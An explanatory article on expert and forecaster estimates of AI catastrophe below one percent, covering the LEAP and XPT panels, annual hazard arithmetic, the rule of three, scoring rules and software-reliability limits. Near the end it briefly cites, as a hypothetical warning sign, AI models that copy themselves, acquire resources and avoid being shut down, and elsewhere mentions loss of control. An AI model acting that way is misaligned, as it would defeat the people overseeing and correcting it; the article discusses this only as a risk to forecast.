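# Estimating probabilities of AI catastrophe below one percent

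## What does a chance below one percent of AI catastrophe mean, and who has given one?

Since the early 2020s, several research groups have asked AI specialists and experienced forecasters how likely AI is to cause a global catastrophe, which usually means an event that kills at least 10% of the world's population, or about 800 million people today. Experts worry that people might cause one by turning very powerful AI into a weapon or by losing control of it, as Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) explains. The groups collect their estimates by elicitation, a planned procedure for getting probability judgments from people or AI models. Typical estimates are several percent for 2100 but mostly below one percent for 2030, with some very far below it.

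### Reading a small probability

A probability can describe how often something happens in the long run. An insurer with records of a million houses can count how many burn down in a year, and that past frequency, called the base rate, is a reasonable guide to next year. A probability can also express a degree of belief, which is how confident a person is, given what they know, that a particular thing will happen. A 0.3% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 has to be a degree of belief, because it concerns a single event and there are no earlier AI catastrophes to count. Someone who holds that belief thinks the catastrophe is about as likely as drawing a red ball at random from an urn with 3 red balls and 997 white ones.

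Calibration connects the two meanings. A forecaster is well calibrated if, of all the events she gives a 1% chance, about one in a hundred happens. Her judgments as a group therefore have a frequency, even though the single event has none.

Percentages also make small probabilities look more alike than they are. On a scale from 0 to 100, 0.1% and 0.001% are almost at the same point, but they mean one chance in a thousand and one in a hundred thousand. Forecasters therefore compare such figures by ratio, using orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. For example, 0.001% is three orders of magnitude below 1%.

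### The panel of 2026

The most recent large set of human estimates comes from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute runs. LEAP puts new questions to the same people in repeated waves. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a founding panel of 339 experts from industry, academia and policy. The ninth wave ran from May 19 to June 10, 2026, and included a question on an AI-related catastrophe, defined as one in which more than a tenth of the world's population dies within five years (Forecasting Research Institute, *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*). The median expert gave a 0.3% chance by 2030, 2% by 2050 and 5% by 2100. The institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) compares these figures with those from an ensemble of AI models, which gave 0.47% by 2030.

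Half the experts gave answers above the median and half below, so a median doesn't show that they agreed. Across the panel's earlier questions, which covered many kinds of AI developments, Murphy and colleagues found that about half of the total variation in the forecasts came from disagreement between experts and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty.

These figures cover periods of very different length, so it helps to convert them to an annual hazard, the chance that the event happens in a given year if it has not happened before. If the hazard *h* is the same every year, the chance of getting through *n* years without the event is (1 − *h*)^*n*. The cumulative probability *P* is whatever remains, so

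*P* = 1 − (1 − *h*)^*n*, and therefore *h* = 1 − (1 − *P*)^(1/*n*).

The middle of 2026 to the end of 2030 is four and a half years, so with *P* = 0.003 the hazard is about 0.067% a year, or one in 1,500. Dividing *P* by the number of years gives almost the same answer here, but it is inaccurate for large probabilities. For example, a 50% chance over ten years is a hazard of 6.7% a year, not 5%.

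Applied to the later dates, the same arithmetic gives about 0.09% a year for 2031 to 2050 and 0.06% a year for 2051 to 2100. So "0.3% by 2030" and "5% by 2100" sound like very different levels of alarm, but they describe nearly the same danger per year, added up over a shorter or a longer time. (The middle expert at one date need not be the middle expert at another, so this is a description of the panel and may fit no single member of it.)

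The near-term figure also depends heavily on how fast AI improves. The Forecasting Research Institute asked for the same probabilities under two scenarios. In the slow scenario, AI is only a capable assistant by 2030, and the median expert gave 0.08% by 2030, 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100. In the rapid scenario, AI can match or surpass the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks by 2030, and the figures were 1%, 5% and 10%. The institute described this as a roughly fivefold increase, which is right for 2050 and 2100, but the increase for 2030 is more than twelvefold. In their written reasons, optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress leaves society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether any disaster would grow large enough to kill a tenth of humanity, since some expected smaller disasters to lead to protective rules first.

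### The tournament of 2022

Four years earlier the same institute had run the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT). From June to October 2022, 169 people forecast the risks from AI, nuclear weapons, pathogens and other sources. Some were specialists in those subjects, and the others were superforecasters, people selected for high accuracy on short-run questions in earlier tournaments. Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, described a four-stage procedure in which participants made their own forecasts and then refined them in teams, with prizes for good written arguments.

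Nobody can pay a forecaster today for being right about 2100, so for dates after 2030 the organisers used reciprocal scoring. Each participant also predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would answer, and earned more the closer the prediction came. The people who did best at this tended to give lower probabilities of catastrophe. Hadshar noted that the superforecasters scored higher because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, who are a fairly small social group and have discussed forecasts with one another a lot.

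The median superforecaster gave a 0.38% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, defined as fewer than 5,000 people remaining, and the median AI expert gave 3%. For an AI catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years, they gave 2.13% and 12%. Their estimates for 2030 were much lower, but the ratios between them were much larger. The experts' 0.35% chance of catastrophe was 35 times the superforecasters' 0.01%, compared with less than six times for 2100. The experts' 0.02% chance of extinction was 200 times the superforecasters' 0.0001%, or one in a million.

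The superforecasters also spread the risk over time differently from LEAP's forecasters, placing almost all of it after 2030. Their 0.01% by 2030 implies a risk of about 0.001% a year, and the annual risk implied for 2031 to 2050 is about thirty times higher.

The two groups spent four months exchanging arguments and could earn money for persuasive ones. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) reported in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither group materially changed the other's views.

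### Higher figures from AI researchers

Surveys of AI researchers in general have produced higher numbers. AI Impacts surveyed thousands of them in 2023, and according to its *FAQ* on the survey, the median answer was a 5% chance of human extinction or something similarly bad. For one version of the question, the median was 10%.

Some of the people who build the most advanced systems give even higher figures. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and wrote that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reported that Evan Hubinger agreed with Coxon and put the chance at over 10% within the next decade. Hubinger leads the company's alignment science team, which works on getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. He thinks the risk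 from present models is low, but he worries about superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, arising once AI systems improve themselves, as quoted in Fox LA's *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'*.

Hubinger's figure of ten percent over ten years is a risk of about 1% a year. That is more than fifteen times the annual risk that the LEAP median implies up to 2030, even though Hubinger meant the death of all humans and LEAP meant the death of a tenth of them.

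Other researchers gave warnings without numbers. Samuel Marks, who also leads a research team at Anthropic, wrote that extinction or something similarly bad could come in the next few years. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, reported that Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI, saw a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control in the very near term. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) collected older personal estimates. The Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton put the chance of extinction at 10% to 20%, Elon Musk said up to 20%, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly".

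These are remarks by individuals who were not asked a common question with a fixed event and date. Axios observed that inside an AI lab, "10%" can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology. A LEAP respondent who enters 0.3% is instead estimating the chance of a specified event by a set date.

| Date of estimate | Who | Event | Horizon | Probability | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
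| June–Oct 2022 | XPT superforecasters (median) | AI kills more than 10% of people within five years | 2030 / 2050 / 2100 | 0.01% / 0.73% / 2.13% | Hadshar |
| June–Oct 2022 | XPT AI experts (median) | Same | 2030 / 2050 / 2100 | 0.35% / 5% / 12% | Hadshar |
| June–Oct 2022 | XPT superforecasters (median) | AI leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive | 2030 / 2050 / 2100 | 0.0001% / 0.03% / 0.38% | Hadshar |
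| June–Oct 2022 | XPT AI experts (median) | Same | 2030 / 2050 / 2100 | 0.02% / 1.1% / 3% | Hadshar |
| May–June 2026 | LEAP experts (median) | AI-related catastrophe: more than 10% of people die within five years | 2030 / 2050 / 2100 | 0.3% / 2% / 5% | Forecasting Research Institute |
| Sept 2026 | Evan Hubinger | AI kills all humans | Ten years | Over 10% | Axios |

### How much the definition matters

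*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) seems at first to contradict most of the table. It reports a three-round Delphi study of 272 experts, conducted in late 2025, in which participants answered anonymously, read one another's reasons and could then revise their answers. The experts assigned probabilities to five levels of severity for each of 24 kinds of AI risk. Assuming that governments and companies carry on as they are, they gave 18 of the 24 at least a 10% chance of catastrophic harm within five years. The figure for AI systems with dangerous capabilities, such as deception or skill at designing weapons, was 21.5%. Even in a scenario with pragmatic countermeasures, all 24 stayed above 5%.

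LEAP's 0.3% covers nearly the same years. Much of the gap comes from the Delphi study's lower threshold for "catastrophic", which started at one million deaths, about an eight-hundredth of the toll that LEAP requires. A financial loss of more than 100 billion dollars also qualified, even if nobody died, and MIT FutureTech's published scoring guide also lists global democratic collapse and a total surveillance state. Victims reported nearly 21 billion dollars of cybercrime losses to the FBI in 2025, so five such years would pass 100 billion. Saeri and colleagues warned that the thresholds for different kinds of harm may not be equivalent, and that some experts may have thought mainly about money because it is easy to quantify. They also reported means, which a few very high answers can pull upward, while LEAP and the XPT reported medians.

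LEAP allows a cleaner comparison, because there the same panel judged a large and a small event in the same weeks. The median expert gave 62% to an AI-driven event that causes at least 50 deaths or 100 billion dollars of damage by 2050, and 2% to one that kills a tenth of humanity by the same year. That is a factor of about thirty, with the panel and the date held fixed. (The format in which people give their answers can move small numbers too.)

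Definitions easily get lost when people repeat the numbers. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) presented the Delphi result as a one-in-five chance of dangerous weapons capabilities or mass harm "that could kill millions", but its opening summary didn't mention that financial losses alone could meet the threshold. The Forecasting Research Institute reported Amodei's 25% chance of things going very badly as a 25% chance of human extinction.

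### Why the decimal places matter

The differences between these small probabilities can matter because an expected loss is the size of a loss multiplied by its probability.

Suppose a government could cut the chance of an AI catastrophe by a tenth by spending one trillion dollars, and that it will pay up to ten million dollars to avert one expected death, roughly the value US agencies use. Suppose also that a catastrophe would kill 800 million people, the minimum under the usual definition. If the chance of catastrophe is 1%, the measure averts 800,000 expected deaths at 1.25 million dollars each, which is well under the limit, so the government should buy it. At 0.1%, it averts 80,000 at 12.5 million dollars each, slightly over the limit. At 0.001%, it averts 800 at 1.25 billion dollars each.

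The answer also depends on the price. If the same measure cost one billion dollars, it would be worth buying even if the chance were 0.001%. The XPT participants seem to have reasoned similarly. Hadshar reported that when the organisers asked how they would divide an extra 10,000 dollars among existential risks, both groups gave AI the largest share, including the superforecasters, who had put the chance of extinction from AI this century at well under one percent.

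## How could anyone check a one-in-a-thousand estimate?

A few months of records are enough to show whether a weather forecaster is well calibrated, because they include many rainy days. A one-in-a-thousand estimate of a single event is much harder to check, because there is only one outcome to compare it with.

In the 2022 tournament, the median chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 was 0.01% among superforecasters and 0.35% among AI experts. If 2030 ends without one, the superforecasters will have given that outcome a 99.99% chance and the experts 99.65%. By Bayes' rule, the outcome should shift the odds towards the superforecasters by a factor of 1.0034, the ratio of those two figures. Someone who had thought the two groups equally likely to be right should then favour the superforecasters by only 50.09% to 49.91%. A catastrophe would shift the odds towards the experts by a factor of 35.

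### Counting events that do not happen

Many rare-event questions together can show much more than one. Suppose someone gives a 1% chance to each of *n* unrelated events, and none of them happens. If 1% was right every time, the chance of such a clean record was 0.99^*n*. Statisticians usually reject a hypothesis if results like theirs would have had less than a 5% chance under it. Here that takes *n* > ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 ≈ 298, so 299 questions are enough. The same calculation for 0.1% gives 2,995. For any small probability *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, and ln 0.05 is almost exactly −3, so

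*n* ≈ 3/*p*.

After *n* trials without an event, 3/*n* is an upper limit on the event's probability, with 95% confidence. Statisticians call this the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended it to surgeons who reported operations with no complications. A surgeon who has done 300 operations without a complication may still have a complication rate of 1%.

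If none of 299 events happens, that shows 1% was too high an estimate, but it cannot distinguish 0.1% from one in a million. The test can also fail by bad luck. Even if the true chance is 0.1%, there is a 26% chance that at least one of the events happens, and then the analyst can no longer reject 1%. An analyst can sometimes detect estimates that are too low sooner. If a forecaster gives 0.1% to each of 300 events and two of them happen, her estimates were probably too low, because the chance of two or more was under 4%.

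What people should conclude from a clean record also depends on what they believed before. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) discusses a new contrast agent for X-rays that had caused no serious reactions in 167 patients. The rule of three gives a 95% upper limit of 1.8% on the risk. But the old agent had caused such reactions in only 0.15% of patients. When Winkler and colleagues assumed at the start that the new agent was probably about as safe, their 95% limit was 0.11%. They also tried several starting assumptions that statisticians regard as neutral, and even these led to very different answers.

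### Questions that share a cause

The rule of three assumes that the events are independent, and events involving AI mostly aren't. Whether AI causes a deadly cyberattack, a pandemic or a financial crash by 2030 depends on how capable AI has become by then. Suppose 300 questions fall into 30 groups of ten, and all ten questions in a group always turn out the same way. There are then only 30 independent observations, so if none of the events happens, the rule excludes only probabilities above about 10%.

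Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, used a formula for the less extreme cases. They were assessing software that has to respond correctly to a series of demands, such as the protection system of a nuclear plant. Let *x* be the chance of failure on any one demand and λ the chance that one failure follows directly on another. The chance of *n* demands without a failure is

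(1 − *x*) × (1 − (1 − λ)*x*/(1 − *x*))^(*n*−1).

If λ equals *x*, the demands are independent and this reduces to (1 − *x*)^*n*. If λ is 1, it reduces to 1 − *x*, so a thousand demands provide no more evidence than one. The number of failure-free trials needed to reject a 1% failure probability is 299 if the demands are independent, about 590 if λ is 50%, and nearly 3,000 if λ is 90%. Forecasting questions don't come in a sequence like this, but correlation between them similarly increases the number needed.

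Salako and Zhao (2022) showed in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* that more clean trials can make a cautious assessor less confident. A run of 3,000 trials without a failure has a 5% chance of happening if the trials are independent and each has a 0.1% chance of failure, but a 90% chance if the trials either all succeed or all fail and the chance of failure is 10%. An assessor who suspected from the start that the trials might be linked should therefore suspect it more as the clean run gets longer.

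### Scoring rules near zero

Forecasting tournaments grade people with scoring rules, which are formulas that turn a forecast and an outcome into a penalty. A common one is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If the true chance is *p*, the average penalty for a forecast of *f* is (*f* − *p*)² higher than for a forecast of *p*. So when the true chance is 0.1%, a forecast of 1% adds 0.009², or 0.000081, to the average penalty, while a forecast of zero adds 0.001², or 0.000001. Someone who calls the event impossible therefore gets a lower average penalty than someone whose estimate is ten times too high.

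Jewson (2018), in *The problem with the Brier score*, thought it a serious flaw that the score can favor a forecast of zero for an event that sometimes happens. In his main example, an event happens one time in ten, and a forecast of zero gets a better score on average than a forecast of one in four. The same is true when the true chance is one in 1,000 and the rival forecast is one in 400. Jewson admitted that he was appealing to intuition and could not prove mathematically that the score was wrong. He wanted meteorologists to replace it with the likelihood, which is the probability the forecaster gave to what actually happened.

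The logarithmic score is based on that likelihood. The penalty is −ln *f* if the event happens and −ln(1 − *f*) if it doesn't, in units called nats. The average extra cost of forecasting *f* when the truth is *p* is

*p* ln(*p*/*f*) + (1 − *p*) ln((1 − *p*)/(1 − *f*)).

| Forecast, when the true chance is 0.1% | Average extra Brier penalty | Average extra log penalty (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.000001 | Infinite, because the penalty is infinite if the event happens |
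| 0.01% | 0.00000081 | 0.0014 |
| 0.1% | 0 | 0 |
| 1% | 0.000081 | 0.0067 |

On both scores, a forecaster does best on average by reporting the probability she believes. The scores rank wrong forecasts differently, and only the log score gives a forecast of zero an infinite average penalty when the event is possible. But even on the log score, if the true probability is 0.1%, a forecast of 1% worsens the average score nearly five times as much as a forecast of 0.01%. A forecast would have to be more than 2,000 times too low to worsen it as much as the 1% forecast does. These averages are over a very large number of questions. On a set of 100 questions where nothing happens, a forecaster who is too low scores better than one who is right.

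### The same limit in software

Engineers ran into this problem decades ago with the software that controls aircraft. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a system that should have no more than a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Such a system runs for about ten billion hours, on average, before it fails, so testing one copy until it failed would take over a million years. Testing 10,000 copies at once would still take 114 years, and one failure is too few to estimate the rate well.

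Engineers had hoped to avoid such long tests by having three teams write the same program separately and letting the computer follow the majority. If each version fails once in a million runs and the failures are independent, two versions fail together only about three times in a trillion runs. At one run per second, the system then has about a 10⁻⁸ chance of failing within an hour. With the same failure rate per version but without independence, that chance could be anything from zero to about 10⁻².

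No feasible test can settle whether the versions fail independently. Butler and Finelli imagined versions that each fail once in 100,000 hours and fail together once in ten million hours. A century of testing would most likely turn up no joint failure, and engineers who took that as proof of independence would calculate a failure rate more than 300 times too low. Joint failures were common enough to count when Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs, and they found far more shared errors than independence would predict.

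Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion by asking what an observer should believe after a period without failures. For an observer who starts with no relevant knowledge, the chance that a program which has run for *t*₀ hours without failing will run for another *t* hours is

*t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*).

After 1,000 hours without a failure, there is an even chance of another 1,000 without one. An observer would need to have seen a billion failure-free hours, or about 114,000 years, to have an even chance of a billion more. Evidence that the developers' earlier programs had worked well would raise this confidence, but not by much, according to Littlewood and Strigini's calculations.

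The same arithmetic applies to AI. ChatGPT came out four years ago, and no AI catastrophe has happened since. For someone who knew nothing else, that record would support only an even chance of another four years without one. The median LEAP expert's estimate of 0.3% by 2030 is equivalent to a risk of about 0.067% a year. By the rule of three, it would take about 4,500 years without a catastrophe to show that the risk is no higher than that. So the 0.3% must rest almost entirely on the experts' reasons for thinking a catastrophe unlikely.

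Such an estimate could still be correct. Littlewood and Strigini pointed out that some products containing complex software have proved extremely reliable over years of use in very many copies. People can also know a tiny probability without any test if they understand the process behind it. *The limits of forecasting methods in anticipating rare events* (Goodwin and Wright, 2010) gives the example of the UK lottery, where any set of numbers had one chance in 13,983,816 of being drawn.

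### Should governments ignore the numbers?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, argued in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic in only three ways, and that none of them works for AI extinction risk. They think this risk has no track record or known mechanism.

The usual way is to count similar past events, but Narayanan and Kapoor saw none similar enough. Animal extinctions and the industrial revolution can't be used to estimate whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. Another way is to calculate the probability from a theory. That works for asteroids, because scientists can extrapolate from thousands of small impacts to large ones and use physics to work out how large an impact would be catastrophic. Nobody has a comparable theory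 of technological progress and governance. That leaves personal judgment, which people might accept from a forecaster with a good record, but Narayanan and Kapoor argued that nobody can measure skill at forecasting such rare events.

They supported this last claim with a thought experiment. Forecaster F knows the true chance of every event and reports it. Forecaster G does the same but never reports a chance below 1%. The two forecast different sets of events, whose true chances are spread evenly between 0 and 1. For a 95% chance of seeing F outscore G, each would have to make about a hundred million forecasts under the log score, or about a trillion under the Brier score.

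Those enormous numbers depend on the set-up. Only one event in a hundred has a true chance below 1%, so G's error rarely matters. F and G also answer different questions, so luck affects their scores much more than the small difference between them does. Suppose they both answered the same 300 independent questions, each about an event with a true chance of 0.1%. F would then win on either score unless two or more of the events happened, and the chance of that is less than 4%. A few hundred suitable questions can therefore reveal that someone overestimates rare events, but nobody has that many independent questions that resemble AI extinction.

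Narayanan and Kapoor also suspected that the published estimates are too high. They argued that people who fear AI may be more likely to join the field, and that the log score gives an unsure forecaster a reason to report the high end of her range, because it penalizes her infinitely if she says zero and the event happens. The scoring argument is weaker than it looks, because a forecaster who thinks 1%, 0.1% and 0.01% equally plausible gets the best expected score by reporting their average, 0.37%. That is nearly four times her middle value, but it is also the probability she gives the event, so she isn't exaggerating.

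Their political argument doesn't depend on whether forecasts can be scored. A government that restricts what people may do owes them a justification, and "a group of forecasters said 3%" is a weak one. They don't object to forecasts of AI milestones, such as benchmark results or economic effects, where forecasters can build a track record.

The economist and columnist Tim Harford doubted that the numbers are useful even for discussion. Philip Tetlock, who pioneered forecasting tournaments, made forecasters accountable by defining the event precisely, setting a deadline and waiting. In *The problem with P(doom)*, Harford (2026) called this "not wholly satisfactory" when the event is everyone's death. He added that even an accurate number can miss what matters. For example, a mainframe manufacturer once carefully forecast the world's demand for computing power but didn't consider whether people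 would want it in mainframes or laptops.

Ezra Karger, a research director at the Forecasting Research Institute who helped run the 2022 tournament, defended the practice in an interview, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024). He spoke generally and did not mention Narayanan and Kapoor's essay, although he had commented on a draft of it. He mainly argued that decision-makers rely on forecasts whether or not anyone writes them down. Members of Congress who hold a hearing on the dangers of AI, for example, already assume that the risk is large enough to matter. If people state their numbers, others can at least see where they disagree.

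Karger agreed that nobody can check the numbers directly. For events as rare as one in a billion, he said, "You'll never really know who was right." He therefore recommended testing a decision with both the superforecasters' figure and the experts'. If the best choice is the same at 0.3% and at 3%, it doesn't matter who is right. If the best choice changes, the decision-maker should be less sure of it.

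This is close to Narayanan and Kapoor's own proposal to choose policies that make sense across a range of risk estimates. They added that the policies should be helpful even if the risk is negligible. That condition is much stricter, because it excludes any costly measure whose only benefit is to prevent a catastrophe. They also wrote that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk, which is a judgment about how likely a catastrophe is under different policies, and nobody can check that either. Their essay gives good reasons not to base a law on a bare 0.3%, but a government that ignores the figure will still be acting on some estimate of the risk.

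### Indirect checks

Researchers can still test forecasters on other kinds of rare events. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that most of the evidence on forecasting comes from questions whose true answer lies between 20% and 80%. He wants to start with events that have a known base rate and move gradually to events with weaker ones. One could first ask for the chance that lightning kills a random person this year, then for the same chance fifty years from now, when technology may have changed it. A forecaster who gives 1% to things that happen once in 10,000 times probably makes a similar error in her AI estimates, although doing well on lightning doesn't prove that someone can judge AI.

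Another check is whether a person's probabilities are consistent with each other. The chance of a catastrophe by 2030 can't be higher than the chance by 2050, and extinction can't be more likely than the death of at least a tenth of humanity. The AI forecasters whose figures Harford quoted pass this kind of test, since they gave less than 5% to an AI catastrophe by 2050 and 8.5% to a catastrophe from any cause. Failing the test shows that at least one estimate is wrong, but estimates that pass may still be far off, since these forecasters would also pass if they divided all their figures by a hundred.

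Reciprocal scoring, which the 2022 tournament used for its long-range questions, gives people a reason to think hard about questions that nobody can settle. Karger described an experiment with 1,500 members of the public on short-run questions. The researchers paid a third of them for accuracy and a third under reciprocal scoring, for predicting what superforecasters would say. The rest had no such incentive. The first two groups were about equally accurate, and both beat the third. But reciprocal scoring can only help as far as the superforecasters are right. Narayanan and Kapoor also warned that participants in later tournaments may start from the 2022 tournament's published medians.

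The last possibility is to watch for precursors, smaller or earlier events that should become more common if a catastrophe is becoming more likely. Nuclear engineers use near-accidents at reactors this way. The Forecasting Research Institute now asks AI models about losses of at least a billion pounds or a thousand lives, and Harford thought people might learn something about the larger losses by observing these smaller ones. Forecasters can build a record on the smaller losses fairly quickly. Extrapolating from a thousand deaths to 800 million would still be a matter of judgment.

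Precursors seem unlikely to settle the main disagreement soon. In a follow-up to the 2022 tournament, the institute brought together 22 people, some worried about AI and others sceptical. The worried group put the risk by 2100 at 25% and the sceptics put it at 0.1%. The researchers asked both groups how various events by 2030 would change their estimates. The sceptics said, for example, that theirs would rise tenfold, to 1%, if an independent evaluator found that AI models can copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down, but they gave this only about a 1% chance of happening by then. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that even the most informative of these questions would be expected to narrow the 25-point gap between the groups by only about one percentage point.

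## How accurate have people been on rare events that could be scored?

Researchers have scored people's judgments of several kinds of rare events, including unusual causes of death, border changes and the spread of nuclear weapons. People overestimated the chances of some of these events and underestimated the chances of others. Very few of the scored forecasts are known to have given a single event a chance between zero and 1%.

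### Causes of death

Some events are rare for any one person but happen often enough in a large country for officials to count. *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events* (Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues, 1978) covers 41 causes of death in the United States, from botulism to heart disease. In one experiment, 74 students estimated how many Americans die of each cause in a year. As a reference point, the researchers told 40 of them that motor vehicle accidents kill 50,000 people a year, and the other 34 that electrocution kills 1,000.

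The students knew roughly which causes of death were more common, but their estimates were much too close together. Botulism killed about two people a year, and the geometric mean of the estimates, which limits the effect of a few huge answers, was 379 in the first group and 88 in the second. Heart disease killed 738,000, and the means were 25,900 and 21,503. Heart disease therefore killed about 369,000 times as many people as botulism, but the first group's mean estimates differed by a factor of only 68.

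The students overestimated causes of death that were rare compared with the others on the list, so the common summary that people overestimate rare events is too broad. Heart disease killed 0.36% of the roughly 205 million people in the United States each year, and the students underestimated it about thirtyfold. The first group's estimates went from too high to too low at around 800 deaths a year, or four per million people. In the second group, which had heard the smaller reference number, the change came at around 250 deaths. A chance of 0.3% would have been near the top of this list, so the experiment gives no reason to think that people generally overestimate probabilities of that size, including the probability of AI catastrophe.

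In another experiment, 111 students and 77 members of the League of Women Voters, a civic group, judged which of two causes of death killed more people and by what factor. The students chose correctly 71% of the time and the League members 77%, but the median student's factors were off by 22.5 times on average. The answers were still largely consistent with one another. As a group, the students judged accidents 26 times as deadly as strokes, though strokes actually killed nearly twice as many people. They judged strokes 10.5 times as deadly as emphysema and accidents 269 times as deadly as emphysema, close to the 273 implied by their other two answers.

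Lichtenstein and colleagues suspected that people judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind, and that news coverage distorts these judgments. Over 184 days, they counted 9.6 times as many deaths by homicide as by suicide in the local newspaper, although suicide was more common. Warning people about such biases and asking them to compensate didn't help.

*Judgments of Risk Frequencies* (Hertwig, Pachur and Kurzenhäuser, 2005) compared four possible explanations with people's answers, and two fit about equally well. One is that people recall cases among those they know. The other is that people have a fair sense of how common each cause is, but their estimates drift towards the middle, so they would overestimate rare causes and underestimate common ones even without the influence of news coverage.

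In *The perception of dramatic risks*, Pachur disputed the 1978 conclusion that people overestimate dramatic deaths in particular. He found that deaths among people's acquaintances influence their judgments more than media coverage does, according to the Technical University of Munich's *People don’t overestimate the frequency of dramatic causes of death* (2024). Someone forecasting an AI catastrophe has no such deaths to recall.

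In *Expert Judgement of Probability and Risk*, Wright, Bolger and Rowe (2009) reviewed the nine studies that had compared experts' judgments of risk with the public's, and found little evidence that the experts were more accurate.

### Small probabilities in forecasting tournaments

A much larger set of scored judgments comes from the Good Judgment Project, whose members forecast world events from 2011 to 2015 in tournaments sponsored by a US intelligence research agency. One question was whether North Korea would detonate a nuclear bomb before a certain date. In *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2018) analysed 888,328 of these forecasts, made by 1,832 people on 380 questions.

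They tested whether fine distinctions between probabilities carried any information by dividing the scale into seven equal bins, replacing every forecast with the midpoint of its bin, and comparing the Brier scores before and after. Every forecast between 0% and 14% therefore became about 7%. If forecasters can't tell a 1% chance from a 7% chance, this rounding shouldn't make the scores worse.

Rounding superforecasters' estimates made their scores in the lowest bin 86% worse on the average question and 32% worse on the median one. In the bin around 50%, the average loss was under 2%. The Early Warning Project's *When It Comes to Forecasting, Put a Number On It* reported Friedman's conclusion, from an earlier version of the analysis, that forecasters gained most from precision at very small probabilities and could reliably tell a 2% chance from a 5% one.

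The published results support this for superforecasters but not for everyone. Across all forecasters, rounding in the lowest bin made scores 3.4% worse on the average question but slightly better on the median question. Under logarithmic scoring, rounding improved the median by 7.5%. Logarithmic scoring penalizes confident mistakes heavily, and ordinary forecasters made enough of them that a rounded forecast of 7% often scored better than their own numbers.

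The 86% figure needs care because Brier scores, where lower is better, are small for unlikely events to begin with. Moving a correct forecast by five percentage points adds 0.0025 to the average score, whatever the true chance is. That is a 1% increase for an event with a 50% chance, where the average score was 0.25, but a 13% increase for an event with a 2% chance, where it was 0.0196. The contrast between the lowest bin and the middle one is therefore partly arithmetic. Still, rounding could not have worsened the superforecasters' scores at all if their small numbers had been guesswork.

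None of this tests whether anyone can tell 0.3% from 0.03%. Friedman and colleagues grouped all forecasts up to 14% into one bin and gave no separate results for chances below 1%. Nearly three-quarters of the forecasts were multiples of five percentage points, and 19% were exactly 0% or 100%. Many of the other extreme forecasts were easy because they were made shortly before the question closed. About one forecast in eight was made within two weeks of the closing date and gave a chance of at most 5% or at least 95%. On average, people made their forecasts 76 days before a question closed, whereas a forecast of AI catastrophe by 2030 has to look several years ahead.

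Prediction markets, where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, can overstate very small probabilities. At most racetracks, long shots win less often than their odds imply, a pattern economists call the favourite-longshot bias. Prediction markets can leave a similar error uncorrected because traders earn so little by correcting it. Suppose a contract that pays one dollar if something happens within four years costs one cent, and the true chance is 0.1%. A trader who bets against the event must put up 99 cents to make an expected profit of 0.9 cents. That return is less than a quarter of a percent a year, which is usually less than a savings account pays. A price of one cent can therefore mean that the true chance is 1% or far less. Markets on AI catastrophe have the further problem that people who bet on it might not be alive to collect.

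### Borders and nuclear weapons, 25 years later

Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues scored much longer-range forecasts in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*. In 1988, 13 people estimated the chance that each of 21 countries or groups would openly become a nuclear power within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997, 34 people answered nearly the same questions and also judged 40 possible secessions and border changes. By 2022, when all the answers were known, India, Pakistan and North Korea had become declared nuclear powers, and nine of the 40 border questions had ended in a change.

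The researchers compared topic specialists, other well-educated forecasters, and a simple rule that gave every case the base rate for its topic and period. The rule had an unfair advantage because the researchers took those base rates from the actual outcomes. Lower Brier scores are better.

| Topic and period | Share of cases where change happened | Base-rate rule | Non-specialists | Specialists |
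|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, 5 years | 2% | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Nuclear weapons, 10 years | 10% | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Nuclear weapons, 25 years | 12% | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Borders, 5 years | 10% | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Borders, 10 years | 13% | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Borders, 25 years | 23% | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

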